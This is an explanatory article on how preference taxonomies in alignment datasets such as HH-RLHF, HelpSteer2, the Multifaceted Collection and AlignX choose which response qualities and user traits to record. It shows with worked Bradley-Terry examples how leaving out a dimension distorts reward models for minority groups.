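# What preference taxonomies in alignment datasets include and what they leave out

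## What is a preference taxonomy, and what happens when it lacks a dimension?

A preference taxonomy is a list, often hierarchical, of the ways people differ in what they want from an AI model. For example, they may disagree about how long answers should be, whether the tone should be warm or formal, and how much advice about marriage should respect their family's customs. Researchers create these taxonomies when they build preference datasets, which contain prompts, two or more responses to each, and a record of which response someone preferred. An entry in the taxonomy, such as verbosity, is called a dimension. The taxonomies support pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI models serve people whose values and preferences conflict. The choice of dimensions matters because of how preference data trains a model.

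### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure, someone reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each record as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, with no field for who made the choice. Some datasets hold rankings or numerical ratings instead, but pairs remain common because they fit a well-understood statistical model of choice.

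Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, r, meant to predict what people will prefer. The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If response 1 scores 1 point higher, its probability of being chosen is 0.73. A gap of 2 raises that to 0.88, and a gap of 4 to 0.98. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, so adding ten to every score changes no probability. Finally, developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference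 optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model but use the same formula.

### A missing trait, worked through

Suppose that many users compare two replies to a technical question. Reply A is brief and reply B explains every step. Of the users, 60% are experts who favour A by a reward gap of 2, and the other 40% are beginners who favour B by the same gap. Nobody recorded who was an expert. By the formula an expert chooses A with probability 0.881 and a beginner with probability 0.119, so the share of all choices that go to A is

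0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 ≈ 0.576

A reward model that receives only the prompt and the replies has to reproduce this share with a single gap. Solving the formula for that gap gives ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31.

| | Share of users | True gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A | Gap learned without the trait | Gap learned with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | +2 | 0.88 | +0.31 | +2 |
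| Beginners | 40% | −2 | 0.12 | +0.31 | −2 |

A gap of 0.31 describes someone who only slightly prefers A to B, and the population contains no such person. The experts' strong preference for A and the beginners' strong preference for B have mostly cancelled, leaving a slight preference for A because there are more experts. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person such a model describes a "mythical user". If the makers had recorded expertise and given it to the reward model, the fit would have recovered both gaps.

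No number of single choices from unlabelled users can distinguish this population from one in which everybody slightly prefers A, by 0.31, because both would produce the same split. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers cannot identify hidden types of annotator from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more responses. Repeated choices can also help if the data show which ones came from the same user. Over many similar questions, an expert would pick the brief reply about nine times in ten and a beginner about once in ten. One comparison per user is not enough to recover what the population prefers on average, which is why *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many are needed.

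*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) named this problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Its example is an imaginary chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Because the data do not include income, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a great deal.

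This case is worse than that of the experts and beginners. There, the average gap was 0.4 in favour of A, so the learned ranking was at least right for users taken together. Suppose instead that 80% of students prefer other content by a gap of 1, and 20% prefer to hear about the grant by a gap of 5. The average gap is 0.2 in favour of the grant, yet 59% of the choices go against it, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.35 against it. This happens because each choice counts once, however much the student cares. At a gap of 5, the poorer students already pick the grant more than 99% of the time, so caring ten times as much would barely change the total number of choices for it.

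Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two candidate responses, the pooled scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. They also proved that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Hidden context does harm when a trait makes some people like a response more and others like it less, so a preference taxonomy should include such traits. If the hidden influences instead act as the same kind of random noise on every response, the pooled ranking still agrees with the average, by another of their theorems. A rule that gives little extra weight to intense preferences also has some merit, since the people with the most extreme wishes are not always the ones a developer should please.

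Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the effect in real data. HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has one part in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the more harmless one. The hidden context here is which instruction the annotators followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, and the pooled model did so in 25.1%. The pooled model also agreed with annotators about helpfulness slightly less often than the model trained on helpfulness alone (68.2% against 72.6%).

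### What pooling does to groups

In real populations, age seems to be one thing that divides preferences. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked with two models at once and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A pooled leaderboard gives each model a single rank, but Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

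Those are people's rankings of whole models. There is less evidence, of mixed quality, on what happens when developers train on pooled choices. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used two datasets that do describe their annotators: PRISM, which includes demographic details for over 1,500 people, and Community Alignment, which spans several languages and cultures. They trained a small Llama model with DPO and measured how much more probable it made the preferred response than the rejected one. This gap tended to be below average for education groups that had supplied few comparisons. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, so the pattern is only suggestive. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups on controversial topics, and that prompting the models to take a particular group's view was not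 enough to correct this.

A simulation can illustrate the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. One pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group in 56.2% of comparisons and with the other two in 40% to 41%. Separate models for clusters of similar raters raised agreement with the three groups to between 63.5% and 73.1%. However, the pooled model's overall agreement was 46.9%, which is worse than chance, so it had learned little that was useful to any group. The three groups were also equal in size, so the simulation doesn't quite fit the paper's account of a majority crowding out minorities.

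*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides better support for recording the trait. The study used people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one pairwise choice per person for training and holding out other ratings to measure satisfaction directly. For each group, it divided the satisfaction possible under the best single policy for that group by the satisfaction the group got. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under a method that ignored group membership and 1.08 under one that used it. The ratings are of coffee rather than conversation, but they come from people, and the comparison isolates the value of knowing who is choosing.

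A developer who checks only pooled results may never notice that a model mispredicts the groups within a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case of two equal-sized groups, one of which picks option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts 50% overall, which matches the population exactly even though the model is wrong about both groups.

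### Qualities, traits and values

The example of the brief reply involved brevity, which is a quality of a response, and expertise, which is a trait of a person. Anyone can measure brevity without knowing who will read the reply. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward for a personalised model as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. Qualities such as length, tone and formality belong to y, and traits such as age, expertise and personality belong to u. A taxonomy that lists only qualities can establish that people disagree about length, but not which people prefer short replies. Listing traits is useful only if the responses differ in some quality that people with different traits value differently.

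Values are a third kind of entry. A value is a person's belief about what matters or how people ought to live, such as the importance of tradition or of deciding for oneself. A demographic label is a poor substitute for it because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, such labels identify a group without explaining why any member holds a belief. Values also differ from tastes. Two people may both like short, plain answers but disagree entirely about whether a daughter should move abroad against her parents' wishes. Some variation fits none of the three kinds. Gârbacea (2026) observes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the same person may want different replies when browsing idly and when making a critical decision.

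Much of the literature does not distinguish values from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers that deal centrally with value alignment, selected from 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works on training from human feedback. Of the 94, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% name no specific group of people whose values the model should follow. Two of the review's co-authors judged each paper against a list of questions. They agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a paper equates values with preferences and in about 75% on whether it defines values, so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. The sample is also skewed towards papers that equate the two, because papers that cite the founding works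 of preference training are likely to be framed in terms of preferences. The findings therefore describe that tradition better than they describe value alignment research as a whole.

Whether the substitution does harm depends on what drives people's choices. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines the PRISM conversations that were explicitly about values or controversial subjects, where agreement with a response's values should matter most. Only 11.4% of users' written explanations for their choices mentioned agreement with values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two responses grew further apart in the values they expressed. It was 5.7% in the closest quarter of pairs, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two, and 10.4% in the most distant. The true share could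 well be higher, because a language model sorted the explanations and a user who calls a reply helpful may partly mean that they agree with it. Even so, a reward model fitted to these choices would mostly learn what makes a reply useful and correct. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats preference judgments as evidence about values, but not as interchangeable with them.

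### Three ways for a dimension to be missing

The most obvious gap in a taxonomy is a dimension that nobody included. Imai and colleagues note that HH-RLHF contains no demographic information about its annotators, so researchers can't use it to find out whether annotators' preferences differed by age or education.

A taxonomy can also list a dimension along which the annotators or the responses don't vary. If every annotator is an expert, the data don't show what beginners prefer. A choice between two responses of the same length doesn't show whether the annotator prefers longer or shorter ones, because the formula uses only differences in score.

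Finally, the makers may record a dimension that developers then leave out of training, for example by pooling the two parts of HH-RLHF and dropping the label that separates them. The remedy depends on the gap: a longer list of dimensions, more varied people and responses, or a reward model that takes the recorded information as an input. Reading a taxonomy reveals only the dimensions it lacks. Finding the other gaps requires checking who answered, what they chose between, and which columns of the data the model was trained on.

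## Which qualities of a response do the lists name?

The earliest widely used lists describe what makes an answer good in general, rather than how people differ. HH-RLHF lists only two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose not to define either term and let crowdworkers interpret them "as they see fit". Two annotators with different ideas of helpfulness could therefore disagree without the data showing why. The prompts also limit which disagreements can appear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted 18,064 HH-RLHF examples by subject and found that they were mostly about factual matters, with less about morality and relationships than in Community Alignment.

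Later datasets split quality into parts. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They used separate scores to make scoring less ambiguous, which may have helped a little. A reward model trained with the four scores predicted human choices in 71.0% of cases across four datasets, against 69.9% for one trained with a single overall score. The gain could also be because GPT-4 rated responses side by side when it gave the separate scores. However, Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into one to train the reward model, so its output can't reflect a user's preference for honesty over helpfulness.

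*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) rates responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Hardly anyone wants an incorrect answer, but people want different amounts of complexity and length, so the ratings might have shown how tastes vary. The data cleaning made this variation harder to see because it removed disagreement. Three to five people rated each response, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. The company supplying the annotators removed those who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues then dropped about 10% of samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points.

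The cleaning removed about half of the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. The cleaning makes sense when the goal is a single measure of quality, but it deletes the disagreements needed for pluralistic alignment.

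In the cleaned data, verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that length had little influence on the annotators. But the correlation could also be this low if some annotators preferred long replies and others short ones, as with the experts and beginners whose preferences nearly cancelled out. All the annotators were in the United States, as they were for the original *HelpSteer* (2023), which warned that ideas of helpfulness might differ between cultures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends the series to more languages.

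### Three dimensions with opposite poles

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked instead for dimensions on which people want opposite things. They chose three and wrote two opposing instructions for each.

| Dimension | One pole | The other pole |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the reply | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
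| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with no background missing |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts and had a language model write two responses to each while following one of the six instructions. GPT-4, playing an annotator with that preference, then picked the better fit. They added neutral and negative responses for comparison because a reward model that learned only from pairs of fitting responses worked less reliably in training.

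The "soup" is a mixture of models. Jang and colleagues trained one model for each of the six preferences, then averaged the parameters of three of them to serve a user who wanted, say, simple, detailed and friendly replies. Six models cover 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With 20 two-option dimensions, 40 models would cover more than a million. The method makes preferences easy to combine, but someone has to name them first. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that real people's preferences may fall outside a predefined list and change over time. To test how easily the method takes on new preferences, they added "sassy" and "sarcastic", both under style.

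Researchers still use the three dimensions. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELIP, a dataset with 100 open-ended questions, four responses to each, and eight simulated users, one for each combination of poles. ELIP replaces "unfriendly" with "impersonal", which a real user might ask for. GPT-4o both wrote the responses and picked each user's favourites. *PersonaVLM* (2026) tests personalisation on 1,800 cases from *Personalized Soups*, 600 for each dimension. A model could get them all right without having learned anything about other ways people differ.

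### The Multifaceted Collection

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) aims to cover far more variation. Its dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, starts from a handwritten list of four dimensions, 18 subdimensions and 107 descriptions of what a good response might be like. The paper calls these descriptions "values", though most, such as "Bullet points", concern how a reply reads rather than how people ought to live.

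| Dimension | Subdimensions and their number of handwritten descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formality 2, clarity 2, conciseness 4, vividness 1, format 12, tone 45 | 66 |
| Background knowledge | Basic 1, novice 1, intermediate 1, advanced 1, expert 1 | 5 |
| Informativeness | Depth 3, creativity 6, efficiency 5, practicality 4 | 18 |
| Harmlessness | Accuracy 6, morality 2, trustworthiness 10 | 18 |

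Lee and colleagues' list mostly combines earlier ones. Style, background knowledge and informativeness match the three dimensions of *Personalized Soups*, which they cite as a source, and harmlessness also appears in HH-RLHF. Background knowledge here determines how advanced the reply should be, though the term sounds like a trait of the user.

Tone accounts for 45 of the 107 descriptions. A few are ordinary tones, such as "Polite" and "Funny", but dozens are words from personality psychology, including "Neuroticism", "Excitement-seeking", "Self-pitying" and "Adventurousness". It's hard to say what a neurotic answer to a question about spreadsheets would look like, or why a user would prefer it. These words describe people more naturally than replies, and datasets such as AlignX attach traits to the user instead.

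"Liberalism" also appears under tone. In personality questionnaires, it is a facet of openness to experience and means a readiness to question authority and convention. It is one of the few entries close to a value in the ordinary sense, but listing it under tone classes it as a manner of speaking. The list has no matching entry for conservatism or respect for tradition.

The only description that mentions culture is "Culturally inclusive", listed under morality within harmlessness. It requires a model not to exclude anyone but doesn't specify whose customs to follow, so it is little help to someone who wants marriage advice that respects their own family's customs. Many other harmlessness entries have the same weakness. Nearly everyone wants responses that are "Trustworthy" and have "No severe errors", so these descriptions can't distinguish one person's preferences from another's the way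 "Concise" and "Verbose/lengthy" can.

### From 107 descriptions to 797,904

Lee and colleagues started with 1.27 million prompts from five existing datasets, removed duplicates and sampled 100,000. They wanted to supply the preferences themselves, so they filtered out prompts that already assigned the model a role or manner, such as "Think like you are answering to a five year old". This left 65,653 prompts. The largest source, a set of coding questions, supplied 14,779 of them (23%), and people's values have little bearing on most coding questions.

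For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of preferences, using a set from the handwritten list as an example. Each set was to have one description under each of the four dimensions. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request, and wrote a response that followed it.

One of the prompts asks for a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The set specifies a reply centred on code for style, a reader who grasps basic programming concepts for background knowledge, and several solutions for informativeness. For harmlessness, it has "Ensures code ethics", which would hardly affect how anyone compares the strings. GPT-4 Turbo had to write something for harmlessness whether or not the question gave people anything to disagree about.

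To make preference pairs, Lee and colleagues picked one system message for each prompt and labelled its response as preferred. The rejected response was one that GPT-4 Turbo had written for a different system message, so no person or model chose between the two.

The finished dataset has 6,027 subdimensions, 797,904 unique descriptions and 196,956 system messages. That is just over four descriptions per message, about what one would expect if GPT-4 Turbo had written four each time and almost never repeated its wording. The number of unique descriptions therefore depends mainly on the number of prompts, and doubling the prompts would roughly double it even if the new descriptions covered the same ground.

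The number of dimensions stayed at four because Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to generate "one preference under each of the following four dimensions." They listed some subdimensions of each, followed by "etc.," so the model could add its own. It added "Sensitivity" and "Safety" under harmlessness, for example. They also ruled out personal information, presumably to protect privacy. This discourages preferences tied to a user's age, religion or family.

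Most of the new descriptions are old ones adapted to particular prompts. "Straight-to-the-point code examples" applies conciseness to programming, and "Familiar with basic hotel amenities but unfamiliar with Boston" applies a novice's knowledge to travel. Culture appears again as "Culturally considerate and non-judgmental". Some entries are in the wrong category, such as "Intermediate php knowledge", which is listed under expert.

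As evidence of diversity, Lee and colleagues report that the three descriptions written for the same prompt and dimension share little wording, with an average score of about 0.21 on ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap from 0 to 1. The low score shows that GPT-4 Turbo varied its wording, but not whether the four dimensions cover the ways in which people differ, because two descriptions of the same preference can have few words in common.

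The features listed in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) all concern style. A language model generated features for fixed categories, such as "Tone and Mood" and "Readability Level", and people then curated the features by hand. The resulting 1,010 features yield 434,535 different style prompts.

### What the resulting model learned

Lee and colleagues used the collection to train a model called Janus, starting from the small open model Mistral 7B. To test it, they had GPT-4 Turbo write new system messages, again with a preference for each of the four dimensions. Korean undergraduates aged 20 to 24 compared the replies, using a scoring guide based on the stated preferences. Janus won or tied in 66.4% of comparisons with GPT-4. The result shows that a small model can learn to follow detailed preferences once someone has written them down. However, the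 new preferences stayed within the same four dimensions, and the students judged how well each reply fitted an invented user's wishes rather than their own.

Adding descriptions barely changed the model's average score from a GPT-4 Turbo judge. The score was 4.14 out of 5 with one system message per prompt and 4.17 with three, which provided about three times as many descriptions.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on cross-national opinion surveys, and from a personality questionnaire. For each question, they compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the share of people in the United States and Japan who chose it. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. If 60% of people choose an answer and a model gives it a probability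 of 95%, the distance is above zero even though the most popular answer is also the model's most probable one.

Training moved Janus away from the human distributions, and it moved Mistral 7B Instruct, the standard tuned version of the same base model, about twice as far. Lee and colleagues suggest that their method can help models reflect diverse individuals. But the untuned model was closest to people's answers, so the result is better evidence that the method moves a model less far from those answers than ordinary tuning does. Even that difference may not be due to the list of dimensions, because the two tuned models were trained on entirely different data. The test also doesn't show how well Janus could answer for a particular group if a system message described that group's views.

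### Why the same dimensions keep returning

Researchers can easily vary qualities such as length and tone by adding "be concise" or "be friendly" to a prompt, which gives them pairs of replies that differ in a known way. *ConvoDrift* (2026) pairs formal replies with replies in another style and discards pairs whose meanings are too far apart. This isolates style, but it also tends to remove pairs whose replies give different advice, where a difference in values would be most likely to show.

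A language model can also judge these qualities cheaply. *ConvoDrift* chose Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the preferred replies after checks that included whether each candidate judge gave the same label when asked repeatedly and whether its labels changed with the persona. A judge can do well on these checks without agreeing with people. In *Personalized Soups*, the choice of judge affected which method ranked first. GPT-4 gave the mixture of models the highest average win rate, at 55.2%. Crowdworkers gave it 55.3%, but they gave 58.7% to a method that put the preferences in the prompt during training.

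*APM* (2026) also warns that a model can score well with such judges by always writing long, polite and cautious replies, without working out what any user wants. It therefore assigns preferences to users' attributes at random, so that a model has to infer them from conversations and can't rely on stereotypes. Its examples of preferences are still tone, length and formality.

These qualities also apply to almost any prompt. A request for a poem, a recipe or tax advice can get a short or a long response, but very few requests involve views about duty to one's parents. A researcher who needs every dimension to apply to every prompt will therefore favour style. Jang and colleagues still had to choose 50 test prompts that called for open-ended answers and delete wording that already asked for a particular level of expertise.

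Recent papers still use such dimensions. *TriAlign* (2026) has a model read a user's profile and a question, then choose from fixed options such as intuitive or analytical reasoning. The EVALUESTEER benchmark includes style dimensions as well as values. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) ties preferences to particular tasks and allows them to change, so a user who once kept a journal to a fixed template may now prefer to write freely. But the preferences in its writing and design examples still concern things like length, structure, sources and titles.

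Lee and colleagues had a practical reason for fixing their dimensions in advance. When they let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely, some were irrelevant to the request. One preference for a maths problem involving apples was about nutritional benefits. Others gave away part of the solution to a coding problem. They attribute this to the difficulty of imagining what a user would want, as opposed to what an assistant should do. However, they looked at only ten samples, and the free versions were sometimes more specific to the topic. These results are a reason to check generated preferences for relevance, but weak evidence that a fixed list of four dimensions is the best way to keep them relevant.

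*PrefDisco* (2025) instead uses a model to name the dimensions that matter for each problem. The prompt still steers the model toward familiar dimensions by giving "Technical Depth" and "Visual Learning Style" as sample names and requiring it to classify each dimension as "expertise" or "personal".

Thonet and colleagues give GPT-4o a set of questions and responses and ask it for 20 features on which the responses differ. They then learn from each user's choices how much weight that user puts on each feature. This method needs no list written in advance, but GPT-4o can find only differences that the responses contain. If every response to a question about caring for elderly parents assumes that adult children should put their own careers first, duty to parents won't be among the 20 features, even if it matters a lot to the users.

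## Which traits of the person do persona datasets record?

A persona dataset attaches preferences to a description of a person, so its list of dimensions can include traits that replies don't have, such as age, shyness or a fondness for camping. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) drew up one of the longest such lists, with 90 dimensions, for AlignX, a dataset of 1,311,622 examples. A user's preference on each dimension can be positive, negative or neutral.

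### The 90 dimensions of AlignX

Li and colleagues combined psychological theories, earlier alignment research and topic tags from platforms such as Facebook and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

| Source | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 2 | Young or older, female or male |
| Big Five personality traits | 5 | Openness, agreeableness, neuroticism |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 16 | Sleep, saving, physical safety, recognition from others |
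| Murray's system of needs | 17 | Order, deference, autonomy, aggression, play |
| Alignment research | 7 | Harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, complexity |
| Tags from content platforms | 43 | Anime, cars, finance, stationery and planners, weddings |

The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy runs from bodily needs such as food and sleep up to esteem, knowledge and beauty. Henry Murray's system is a longer list of psychological needs.

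The taxonomy has separate entries for "stationery and planners" and "weddings", but none for religion, political orientation, ethnicity, nationality, income or disability. In the labelling instructions, "conservative" describes an approach to investment, as the opposite of "aggressive". "Saving preference" records whether someone is good at saving money, not how much they earn. "Culture" and "education" are topics that a user likes or dislikes, so they don't record which culture a person belongs to or how long they spent at school. Similarly, liking the topic of weddings doesn't show whether someone expects to choose their own spouse or expects their parents to.

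Murray's needs come closest to values, and some overlap with items on values surveys. Deference covers obeying others and following authority or rules, while autonomy covers independence and resisting influence. But these are needs rather than beliefs, so a person who obeys their elders out of religious duty could get the same deference label as a person who obeys their manager out of timidity. The two may want very different advice about a family quarrel.

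The omissions are surprising because Li and colleagues open their paper by criticising developers for ignoring differences in cultural background, educational level, moral views and political stance. The choice of sources probably explains the omissions. Personality models describe temperament, and a platform's tags sort posts by subject. Neither was meant to list what makes people disagree about an AI model's answers.

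### How a Reddit reply becomes a preference

About 93% of the examples come from Reddit. The rest, which are the examples for the alignment dimensions, come from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each Reddit example starts from a post with replies from several people. An open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, labels every reply on every dimension, choosing from options such as high, low and "Comments alone cannot reflect".

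In a worked example from the labelling instructions, a patient describes a nurse who asked about pregnancy just after hearing about an operation that rules it out, and a commenter replies with a toilet joke. The instructions give the correct labels as low neuroticism and high extraversion, though one joke is weak evidence for either trait.

Li and colleagues then turn the labels for each reply into a row of 270 zeros and ones, three for each dimension. A clustering algorithm sorts the replies to each post into three groups, putting replies with similar rows together. The procedure randomly picks two groups and one reply from each, then marks one reply as preferred. If the preferred reply has a higher level of some trait than the other, the pair counts as a positive preference for that trait. No Reddit user chose between the replies, and the procedure could just as well have marked the other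 one as preferred.

Li and colleagues then construct a user who would have made that choice. They search other posts for replies whose labels resemble those of the preferred reply, and keep 16 as the user's history. They find 16 pairs of replies in a similar way to use as the user's past choices. Since they discard usernames and match only on labels, the 16 replies in a history can come from 16 different people. An AlignX user is a composite of commenters whose replies received similar labels. The procedure can't distinguish two commenters who differ only in their religion. The data also can't show whether real people with a given trait prefer a given kind of reply, because the procedure selects the history to fit the preference.

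Finally, Qwen compares the two replies and writes a description of who would prefer the first. In the example Li and colleagues give it, the preferred reply complains that young people are trying to get a decent job and move out of their parents' house, and can't afford children. The sample answer describes a well-educated, ambitious man who founded a technology startup, although the reply doesn't mention a startup. Qwen may fill in details such as occupation, which is not among the 90 dimensions.

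Four human evaluators gave 500 of the finished descriptions an average of 8.82 out of 10 on criteria that included groundedness and bias, so the startup founder may be an unusually loose case. A larger problem is that Qwen was told which reply was supposed to win before it wrote each description. This may explain much of the descriptions' advantage in testing. Li and colleagues' best model chose the designated reply in 91.44% of test cases when given a description, compared with about 60% when given a history of replies or choices. Li and colleagues call the personas "inferred proxies" rather than verified self-reports.

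### Independent entries and missing entries

In one of several checks, Li and colleagues compared the model's labels with the consensus of four human annotators on 500 examples. The labels matched the consensus 85.07% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 90.37% of the time. The annotators read the same comments as the model, so their agreement with it shows that the model labels comments much as human readers do, but nobody asked the commenters themselves whether they were extraverted.

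A model does less well when it has to infer a user's preferences from a persona. The positive preferences it inferred were correct 35.73% of the time, and the negative ones 41.60%. It found 87% of the actual positive preferences and 83% of the negative ones, but added many that were not there. Together with the figures for neutral labels, these numbers imply that about 80% of the correct labels were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would be right about that often. If the examples that the human annotators checked had a similar mix, 85% agreement is a weaker result than it looks.

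To support their list of dimensions, Li and colleagues report that 99.65% of the 4,005 possible pairs have a correlation below 0.5, which leaves about 14 pairs at 0.5 or more. The strongest correlation, 0.86, is between the need for abasement (submission and accepting blame) and the need for aggression. Li and colleagues suggest that both may express one underlying trait. Qwen may also have had trouble telling the two needs apart in a short comment. Li and colleagues conclude from the low correlations among the other pairs that at least 89 independent dimensions "comprehensively capture user personality".

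The first half of that conclusion does not support the second. Low correlations show that the 90 entries mostly don't duplicate one another, but they don't show whether the list leaves anything out. A list with only three entries (cars, dance and camping) would pass the same test if people's liking for each were unrelated to their liking for the others, and it would still omit religion. Overlap between entries can even help with a gap, because an entry that correlates with an omitted trait can partly stand in for it.

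Labelling errors also make entries look more independent than they are. Random error in two sets of labels pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of label 1 × reliability of label 2)

Reliability here is the share of a label's variation that reflects the trait rather than noise. If two traits correlate at 0.8 in people and each label has a reliability of 0.5, the labels will correlate at only 0.4 and the pair will count as independent.

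Li and colleagues also count 1,210,986 different combinations of preferences in the data, nearly as many as there are examples. But 90 dimensions with three settings each allow about 10^43 combinations, so two examples will rarely match exactly, even if the people they represent differ in only a few ways that matter.

Li and colleagues tested two dimensions outside the list, humour (witty or serious) and pragmatism (practical or theoretical), by training models further on 6,355 examples. A model already trained on AlignX then reached an accuracy of 53.7%, and an ordinary Llama model reached 51.8%. The difference is statistically significant, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so training on the 90 dimensions helped little with new ones. Humour was not entirely new, because "Humor" is already one of the 43 tags, though as a topic rather than a manner of replying.

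### Traits from a census

A census records many of the attributes that AlignX lacks. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of invented Americans whose demographics closely follow those of the US population. Castricato and colleagues started from the American Community Survey's microdata, which contain individual people's answers, so each persona begins with attributes that occurred together in a real person. Ordinary census tables were not enough because they might give the number of nurses and the number of men, for example, but not the number of men who are nurses and over 60.

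The survey does not cover personality, religion or political views. Castricato and colleagues found it hard to generate these more individual parts of a persona by fixed rules, so they selected several categories for each persona and had GPT-4 complete the profile. One profile, quoted in *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), combines an age of 73, the label "Filipino" and "extremely high" openness. The age and ethnicity are based on survey data, but any link between them and the parts GPT-4 wrote depends on which traits GPT-4 tends to give a 73-year-old Filipino.

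Other projects also take demographics from a census and use a language model to generate other traits. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) takes age, gender, education, occupation, region, income and capital gains or losses from census data and has a language model write the rest. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 personas from a census-aligned pool to train an assistant that offers help without being asked. They had a language model play each persona and sorted the resulting preferences into five categories: when to interrupt, which tasks matter most, how much control the user keeps, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting.

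The chip company NVIDIA publishes census-based persona sets called Nemotron-Personas. Researchers have checked the Korean set, released in April 2026, against official figures. It contains a million adult personas and records their sex, age, region, marital status, family type, education, occupation and other attributes. NVIDIA's sources include national statistics, court records of names, a survey of food consumption and private data from the Korean company NAVER. A statistical model draws the attributes, and then Google's Gemma model writes seven descriptions of each persona, covering their work, sports, arts, travel, food and family, plus a summary. None is devoted to belief or politics.

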